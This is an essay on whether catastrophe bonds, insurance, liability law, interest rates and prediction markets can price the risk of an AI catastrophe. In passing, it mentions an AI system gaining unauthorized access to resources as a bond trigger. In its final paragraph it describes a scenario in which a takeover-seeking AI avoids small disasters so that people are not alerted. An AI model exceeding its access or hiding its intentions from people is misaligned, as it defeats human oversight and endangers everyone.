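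### A catastrophe bond for AI

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes raising some of the money through catastrophe bonds. A developer would sponsor the bond, as insurers do for hurricanes, and pay a yearly coupon.

The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a "risk multiple" of four to six. The coupon is the expected loss plus the expected loss times the multiple:

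- 2% + (4 × 2%) = 10%
- 2% + (6 × 2%) = 14%

If five large developers each paid $10m a year, the $50m total would support $357m of collateral at an annual rate of 14% ($50m ÷ 0.14), or $500m at 10%.

The market usually defines the multiple as the coupon paid by the sponsor divided by the expected loss, so the formula counts the expected loss twice. Under the usual definition, a multiple of four to six would give coupons of 8% to 12%, and $50m would support between $417m and $625m. The proposed coupons are five to seven times the expected loss, more than twice the multiple on natural-disaster bonds at the end of 2025. Investors might well demand that much for a risk with no history.

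The 2% is a bigger problem. AI Frontiers presents it as an estimate, without a calculation, and acknowledges that the true probability is highly uncertain. It is close to the average for natural-disaster bonds, which was 2.3% in Tomunen's sample, but the figure for a hurricane bond comes from thousands of simulated storms. The size of the scheme depends heavily on this assumption. Keeping the $50m and the proposal's own formula, other expected losses give very different results:

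| Expected loss a year | Coupon | Collateral that $50m supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% to 3.5% | $1.4bn to $2bn |
| 2% | 10% to 14% | $357m to $500m |
| 5% | 25% to 35% | $143m to $200m |

The top row is probably too generous, because safer bonds usually carry higher multiples.

The $10m premium is also an assumption. AI Frontiers calls it plausible because large developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3bn, so it took in an average of $10m in less than three hours. Developers could afford far more cover if they wanted it or a regulator required it. AI Frontiers suggests that the market could grow to between $3bn and $5bn within years. Trout and colleagues put the limit of private insurance at $50bn, at least ten times as much.

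### What would make the bond pay

Nobody can estimate a catastrophe bond's expected loss until the bond defines which disasters trigger payment. AI Frontiers considers three kinds of trigger. The first is a court award of damages above some amount, which would tie payment to proven harm but might take years. Investors' money could stay frozen while they waited, as it did for about 30 months on one Florida bond after Hurricane Irma. The second is a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to resources above a set level, which would allow faster payment. The third is total AI losses across the industry passing a threshold, which would avoid arguments about whose system was to blame but would let careless developers share the cost of their failures with careful ones.

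AI Frontiers suggests combining them, so that a technical event would move money into a protected account and a court would decide whether to release it. The technical part is difficult because evidence of an AI system's behaviour is often on its developer's computers, whereas weather stations and seismographs belong to neither the sponsor nor the investors. The developer would receive the payout but might also want to hide an embarrassing failure, so investors would need an independent party with access to its records.

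The three triggers could also have very different probabilities, in which case a 2% estimate can't be right for all of them. An AI system might gain unauthorised access to computers several times a year without causing much damage, while courts might take a decade to award $500m for anything an AI system did.

An AI disaster would probably also cause losses for bond investors when their other investments were falling. A hurricane has little effect on stock markets, which is one reason pension funds buy hurricane bonds, but an AI disaster large enough to trigger a bond could send technology shares down sharply. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares. They would lose money on those bets whenever technology shares rose, so they would probably want a higher coupon to compensate.

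The proposal also aims to make developers safer. An independent index would score each developer's precautions, and a better score would lower its coupon. At the proposed rates, a $10m premium buys each developer at most $100m of cover. If the index lowered the coupon across its whole range, from 14% to 10%, the safest developer would save $4m a year on that cover. That is a small incentive for companies that already spend hundreds of millions on safety. The bond might do more by requiring developers to publish measures of risk and accept outside audits.

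### Whether a failed sale would be informative

AI Frontiers argues that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this would suggest that the risk may be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. Investors who expected frequent disasters would refuse to buy, but investors might also refuse because the trigger was vague, because no model of the risk existed, because a fall in technology shares would hurt them at the same time, or because the developer knew more about the danger than they did. Suppose investors would reject a first AI bond nine times in ten if the risk were high and eight times in ten if it were low. A rejection would then raise the odds that the risk was high by only one-eighth.

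Outsiders would learn a little more from a successful sale. An investor seeking its own profit would buy a bond paying 10% a year only if it expected to lose less than 10% a year. That would imply the investor rejected the most alarming forecasts, at least for disasters that met the bond's definition and happened before it matured. It would not show whether the investor put the chance of such a disaster at 5% or 0.01%.

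Price differences between bonds would be more useful than the price of any one bond. If two developers sold bonds with identical triggers, and one had to pay investors 10% and the other 13%, the gap would probably reflect what investors thought of the two companies, since general doubts about AI would affect both bonds. AI Frontiers hopes for such comparisons, but they would require several developers to agree on one definition of disaster.

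Trout and colleagues also doubt that catastrophe bonds would reveal the probability of a disaster, because AI developers know far more than investors and somebody would still have to pay for a costly assessment before the bonds could sell. They add that the bonds are expensive, because investors must hand over the full amount of cover in advance, and that they provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

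### Whether insurers could make AI developers safer

Even if insurers cannot estimate the chance of a disaster well, they might reduce it by requiring precautions. Legal scholars call this regulation by insurance and disagree about how often it works. To lower the risk overall, the precautions have to outweigh moral hazard, the tendency of insured companies to take less care because they are covered.

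Suppose a developer that took ideal precautions would have a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster. Because the developer could not pay for all the damage, it takes fewer precautions and the chance is 2%. An insurer that pays claims without checking the developer's practices might raise the chance to 2.5%. One that inspects the developer, charges more for poor practice and refuses the worst customers might lower it to 1.5%. In his 2025 paper, Trout calls an improvement over the uninsured level, such as this drop from 2% to 1.5%, a net regulatory effect.

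Trout thinks this effect could be greatest for catastrophes that harm people other than the company's customers. Customers can punish a company for a faulty product by leaving, but bystanders cannot. He thinks AI developers may also take too little care because they are racing for market share, their founders tend to be optimistic, and safety research benefits competitors who have not paid for it.

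Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more doubtful, drawing on the history of cyber insurance in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). In an earlier article, Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham collected cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, failed to cooperate with one another, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and conceal information instead of becoming safer. Trout and colleagues concede part of this. They report that cyber insurers and their customers have sometimes hidden the findings of investigations to keep them out of court, and that some scholars think insurance made ransomware more profitable.

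Trout also thinks it would be a mistake to require every AI company to buy insurance. He replies that the law should instead make a few leading developers insure against catastrophes only, preferably through a single mutual that they own together. One insurer with a handful of customers could study each of them closely and would not have to cut prices to keep them. A developer could not meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer that it owns by itself, because it would then be judging its own risk with its own money.

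This plan addresses the complaint about price wars but loses much of the appeal of a market solution. Trout accepts that such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless governments intervene, and a government able to name the developers, define the catastrophes and require the cover could also impose safety rules directly. Trout lists three objections to his plan: insurance could crowd out ordinary regulation, AI risk is difficult to price, and the insurance lobby could become powerful. He favors insurance because he thinks insurers gather information and adjust their demands faster than legislators can. That is plausible for a fast-changing technology, though a monopoly would have less reason to hurry than an insurer with competitors.

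A mutual could press its members to test their models and secure their computers, but it would have much less influence over a terrorist who used a model to design a weapon. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to struggle with criminal misuse, as they have in cyber insurance.

Trout's best precedent is the nuclear mutual, whose members have a reason to press for safety at one another's plants. American electricity companies mostly served separate territories when they set it up, so they had little to fear from sharing what they knew. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. A mutual's inspectors would need to see the newest unreleased models to judge the danger, and competition for market share, which is one of Trout's reasons for wanting insurance, would make developers reluctant to give them that access.

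## Developers, bond investors and bettors: who would lose from misjudging AI catastrophe

Insurers have avoided covering most of the cost of a possible AI disaster, so the losses would fall on other people. Some already have money at stake. Shareholders in an AI company could lose their whole investment. Bond investors lend to governments for up to 30 years, and the interest rate they accept depends partly on what they expect to happen in that time. Bettors can buy contracts on whether AI will wipe out humanity. All of them have some financial incentive to judge the danger correctly, but it weakens as the disaster gets bigger and almost disappears if nobody survives.

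### Developers and their shareholders

Shavell's rule for a judgment-proof company multiplies the probability of an accident by the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller. Suppose an AI developer is worth $2tn, a realistic figure for one of the leaders, and runs a 1% risk of causing a disaster:

| Harm from the disaster | Expected harm | Company's expected cost | Share the company bears |
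|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $1bn | $1bn | 100% |
| $10tn | $100bn | $20bn | 20% |
| $100tn (about a year of world output) | $1tn | $20bn | 2% |

A company this large could in principle pay for a $100bn disaster, though most firms could not. Its shareholders have good reason to worry about disasters of this size, because they might lose much more than the damages if customers left or governments banned the product.

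For larger disasters, the table overstates what victims would receive. Most of the company's $2tn value comes from investors' expectations of future profits, which would vanish after a catastrophe. If the company could raise only $200bn from its cash, computers and buildings, the victims of a $10tn disaster would recover 2% of their losses, even though shareholders would lose everything.

The formula does not work for human extinction. No court would be left to award damages, and an executive would gain nothing by having sold every share the day before. Executives would also die, a far larger loss than money. But they would die even if a rival caused the disaster, so an executive who expects a rival to build a dangerous system anyway may think that holding back would do little for their own safety.

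Developers also have a lot to gain from being first. Suppose six months of extra testing would cut the risk of a $10tn disaster from 2% to 1%, preventing $100bn of expected harm, of which the company would have paid $20bn. Suppose the delay would also lower the company's chance of winning a $1tn market by three percentage points, an expected loss of $30bn. The company would skip the tests, although it would run them if it had to pay for all the harm.

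Even full liability may not be enough to make the company run the tests. If the tests instead halved the risk of a $100bn disaster, they would cut the company's expected liability by $1bn, exactly the expected harm they prevent. The company would still prefer to protect its $30bn, most of which is no gain to society because a rival would otherwise have earned it.

Investors who own shares in all the leading developers have less to gain from a race. They benefit little when one company takes customers from another, and they could lose on all their holdings if a disaster led governments to shut down the industry. They could press developers to slow down, though technology founders often keep voting control.

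### What liability law can change

A company pays for harm only if a court makes it pay or it settles out of court. The formula therefore needs another factor:

private cost = *p* × *c* × min(assets, harm)

where *c* is the chance that the company is held responsible. In the United States, an injured person usually has to prove that the developer was careless or sold a defective product. Carelessness is hard to prove when experts disagree about which precautions are reasonable, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. If a criminal used the system, the developer can also argue that the criminal caused the harm.

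Members of Congress have proposed both raising and lowering *c*. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced three months earlier, would protect developers from some lawsuits over mistakes professionals make when using their systems, if the developers published certain technical information.

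Suppose a new law raised *c* from 20% to 60%. For a 1% risk of a $10tn disaster, the expected cost to the $2tn company would rise from $4bn to $12bn. Even certain liability would raise it only to $20bn, while the expected harm is $100bn. Compulsory insurance or a shared fund could go beyond the company's $20bn by adding other people's money, as the retrospective premiums of nuclear plant owners do.

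When California was considering an AI safety bill in 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to focus less on enforcement before harm occurred and more on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Holding companies responsible afterwards makes sense for a $100bn disaster, which a $2tn company could pay for, but much less sense for a $10tn one. Developers also limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's consumer terms have capped claims at the greater of $100 and the customer's last 12 months of payments. Such terms do not bind bystanders, who would probably suffer most of the harm in a catastrophe.

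### Interest rates as a forecast

Bond investors have far more money at stake than any developer's shareholders, and bond prices change every day. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online post that long-term interest rates could therefore show whether investors expect AI to transform the world. They developed the argument in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023, revised again in June 2026).

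The argument concerns the real interest rate, which is the return on a loan above inflation. In a simple form, it is

r = ρ + γg + δ

Here ρ measures how much people prefer having money now to having it later, g is the yearly growth of their spending, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. The last term, δ, is the yearly probability of extinction, which Chow and colleagues include in ρ. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be rich in ten years or to die before then. If people save less, borrowers have to offer a higher interest rate.

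With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the formula gives:

| What investors expect | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth, no risk of extinction | 1% + 2% = 3% |
| 30% growth, no risk of extinction | 1% + 30% = 31% |
| 2% growth, 5% yearly risk of extinction | 1% + 2% + 5% = 8% |

Real rates never exceeded 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues examined, which go back to the 1980s.

Since nobody knows when transformative AI might arrive, their main model assigns each year a probability of its arrival. In the model, such AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone and an 85% chance of raising growth to 30% a year. A 45% chance of arrival by 2043 raises the 30-year real interest rate by about three percentage points, a 20% chance by 1.1 points and a 10% chance by 0.5. The actual American rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI soon.

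There is some evidence for both parts of the theory. Using survey forecasts from 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates were higher where people expected faster growth. The evidence on extinction is indirect. People in Malawi saved more when a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Young people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are much less likely to finish college. Both groups had good evidence about how long they would live, whereas savers worried about AI have only a disputed forecast.

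### Why real rates have risen

Long-term real interest rates have risen a lot since 2022. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds (TIPS) was about 2.95% on 24 September 2026 (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026). The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026) and 2.95% a few days later (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

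If expectations about AI explained the whole 1.35-point rise in the 30-year rate, the model would imply a chance of a little over 20% that transformative AI arrives by 2043. Halperin, one of the model's creators, does not interpret the market that way. In March 2026, when the rate was 2.75%, he said it was the highest in 20 to 25 years but far below what investors would demand if they shared Silicon Valley's expectations (Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026)).

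Other causes probably explain much of the rise. The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026) attributed the rise to worries about inflation and heavy borrowing by companies. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, linked the rise in real rates across major economies to bond sales by governments and AI companies. Borrowing to build data centres can therefore raise interest rates whether or not bond investors expect AI to cause explosive growth or extinction.

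Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied how estimates of the natural rate of interest moved when investors received news. The natural rate is the real short-term rate expected once temporary shocks to the economy have passed. Estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but the paper's four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the three-day periods around major AI releases. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

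### Falling yields around new AI models

The most detailed study of AI news is Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, updated July 2026). It covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers had already seen some of the models.

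Yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, the falls in yields were too large to be a likely coincidence. Over 30 days on either side, the result was no longer significant after they corrected for testing many kinds of bond.

They then divided the releases by how Metaculus's forecast date for general AI moved around each one. It moved closer for 17 releases and further away for the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where it moved closer. Removing any single release left the results much the same, but removing certain pairs or trios made them statistically insignificant.

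The formula above suggests that faster AI progress should raise yields, but they fell. Taken literally, a standard model implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in that chance add up to almost three points a year. Andrews and Farboodi found these numbers surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

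They also tested whether a change in the risk of extinction could explain everything. Ordinary government bonds and inflation-protected ones would be equally worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk alone should not alter their relative price. It did change for longer maturities, although the evidence was only marginally significant. This suggests that something else changed too, possibly expected inflation.

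Economists have suggested several other explanations:

- AI may make shareholders richer while reducing the wages of people who hold safe bonds. These people would save more because they expected to be poorer. In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the economist Caleb Maresca presents a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.
- The gains from AI may go mainly to wealthy people, who save more of their income, so there is more money to lend.
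- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. But the price of credit default swaps on US government debt barely changed around the releases, which is evidence against this explanation.

Andrews and Farboodi could not determine which explanation was right. They concluded that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but their results do not show whether investors expect it to go well.

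The theory's predictions also depend heavily on who is expected to gain from AI. A year before his paper on falling rates, Maresca assumed in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) that AI would redirect workers' income to people in proportion to their wealth. In that model, expecting such AI was enough to raise one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%.

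### What bond prices reveal about catastrophe

Even if the original formula is right, interest rates are a poor measure of catastrophic risk. In the main model of Chow and colleagues, the 30-year rate is 5.8% if transformative AI has no chance of killing everyone and only 6.3% if it is certain to. A high rate could therefore mean that investors expect either abundance or extinction.

People who fear losing their jobs or property in a disaster they would survive tend to save more as a precaution, and government bonds are a popular place to put the money. Fear of a $10tn disaster could therefore lower the same interest rate that fear of extinction would raise.

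Share prices are also a poor measure of the risk of AI catastrophe. Expected extinction lowers them, while expected growth can raise them but may also lower them by raising interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today.

### Whether anyone can profit from predicting doom

An investor who thinks interest rates are too low can bet against long-term bonds, because a bond's price falls when rates rise. If real rates rose by three percentage points, a fund holding long-term inflation-protected bonds would lose about 60% of its value, and someone betting against it would gain roughly that much. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote publicly that he had made such a bet.

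The objection is that profits are worthless if AI kills everyone, so an investor who bets on extinction has to sell the position beforehand to someone willing to pay for it. A bet on rising interest rates is therefore a bet that other savers will become worried early enough for the investor to enjoy the money. An investor who expects extinction but doubts that others will see it coming has no reason to place the bet.

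Chow and colleagues reply that this excuse works only for someone who believes that AI would take over almost overnight and that financial markets would not see it coming. If the danger became visible over several years, interest rates would rise while investors who had bet on this were still alive to collect. This answer is reasonable for a gradual catastrophe, but it does not cover the sudden one that some of the most pessimistic people expect.

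They also point out that a pessimist can gain by borrowing money and spending it now, even if nobody else changes their mind. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year. If they borrow $10 at no interest, they expect to repay $5 on average. Borrowing remains attractive to them until the interest rate reaches 100%.

But no individual can borrow enough to move interest rates. The world saves tens of trillions of dollars a year, so a billionaire who spent an extra $1bn would hardly change the total. Tens of millions of people would probably have to cut their savings before rates moved noticeably. Real rates therefore reflect the views of the world's savers, weighted by wealth, more than the judgement of the best-informed investors.

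The penalty for error is also unequal. People who spend their savings because they wrongly expect extinction will be poor in old age, while those who wrongly dismiss the danger lose only the chance to have spent the money sooner and may never learn that they were mistaken.

Investors who bet against bonds when the post appeared in January 2023 would have done well. A 1.35-point rise in interest rates cuts the value of a fund of long-term bonds by roughly a quarter, though investors betting against the fund also have to pay interest. Their profit would not show that they were right about AI, because inflation, government debt and corporate borrowing also pushed rates up.

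### Contracts on extinction

A prediction market could ask about extinction directly, but its price would be even harder to interpret. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI wipes out humanity by 2036, and Yes costs 10 cents:

| | Humanity survives | Humanity is extinct |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer of Yes at 10 cents | Loses 10 cents | Is owed $1 but cannot collect it |
| Buyer of No at 90 cents | Gains 10 cents | Loses 90 cents but is dead anyway |

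In a market on human extinction, only the No side can ever collect. A trader trying to make money would pay nothing for Yes, even if they thought extinction was 60% likely, unless they hoped to resell the contract to someone more worried. As with other ten-year contracts, a safe bond paying 4% is a better investment than No unless Yes costs more than about 32 cents, so nobody has a financial reason to correct a price below that level, whatever they believe about AI.

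This is why prices in extinction markets on the play-money site Manifold resemble an opinion poll. Traders who buy Yes are mostly expressing a view, and those with more play money have more influence on the price. Chow and colleagues note that the usual argument for efficient markets doesn't apply to play-money sites or to Metaculus.

Metaculus has no trading, but its forecasters compete for scores, which can reward understating the risk of extinction. The Brier score, in which lower is better, illustrates this, although Metaculus uses a different formula. Suppose a forecaster believes that an ordinary event has a 20% chance of happening. Stating 20% gives an expected score of 0.16, while stating 0% gives 0.20, so the forecaster does best by being honest. If the event is extinction, the site can record a score only if it does not happen. Stating 20% then scores 0.04 and stating 0% scores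 0, so a forecaster who wants the best score should always answer 0%.

Many forecasters probably give their real opinion even without a financial stake, as National Weather Service meteorologists did. But those meteorologists learned from hundreds of results a year, which is impossible for forecasts of human extinction.

### Paying the pessimist in advance

The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, made a bet that avoids the problem of collecting after a catastrophe. In 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, so that Yudkowsky would have the money while it was still useful. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation.

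The bet works like a loan from Caplan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5% a year above inflation, with no repayment if the world ends. To infer their beliefs from it, we have to compare that rate with the rates they could have got elsewhere. If Caplan could have earned 2% above inflation, the bet was worthwhile for him only if he put the chance of doom by 2030 below about 35%. If he could have earned 5%, the limit was about 6%. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed at 2% above inflation, the bet was worthwhile for him only if he put the chance above about 35%, and at 5%, above about 6%.

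The sum was small enough that either man might have accepted a poor deal to make his point. Larger bets would require more trust, because the optimist has to lend money for years to someone who expects never to repay it and has good reason to spend it. Asking the pessimist to lock up $200 as security would protect the lender, but it would defeat the purpose of the bet by leaving the pessimist less money to spend before the catastrophe he expects.

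This makes it hard to build a market from such bets. An exchange can hold traders' deposits until a football match ends, but it cannot do that for a bet that benefits one side only if they can spend the money first.

### Bets on smaller disasters

Bettors can collect on disasters that most people survive. A market might offer contracts on whether an AI system will cause at least 100, 10,000 or 1 million deaths by a certain date. Plagues and wars become rarer with size in a fairly regular way, so the prices might indicate the chance of an even deadlier disaster.

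Suppose the three contracts trade at 20%, 4% and 0.8%, so that each hundredfold increase in deaths makes the event five times less likely. Extending that pattern to the world's 8 billion people gives a chance of extinction of about 0.03%. If the prices were instead 20%, 6.7% and 2.2%, falling threefold each time, the estimate would be about 0.26%, more than seven times as high. A difference of one or two cents in the price of the rarest contract can therefore change the estimate greatly, and Kalshi cannot quote a price below 1 cent.

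The contracts would also need a clear rule for deciding when AI caused a disaster. If researchers used an AI system to help design a virus that then escaped from their laboratory, traders could reasonably disagree about whether that counted. Contracts based on financial losses and catastrophe bonds for AI would have the same problem.

Some traders on Manifold bet on opinions instead, such as whether Yudkowsky will say that he is more than 90% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. That market can pay out before any disaster, but its price forecasts only what he will say.

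Bets on smaller disasters are most useful for estimating the risks of misuse and accidents, which could happen at many scales. They are less useful for estimating the risk of a deliberate takeover by an AI system. Some pessimists expect that such a system would avoid causing small disasters because these would alert people to the danger. If they are right, traders could price every smaller disaster accurately and still know very little about the chance of a takeover.
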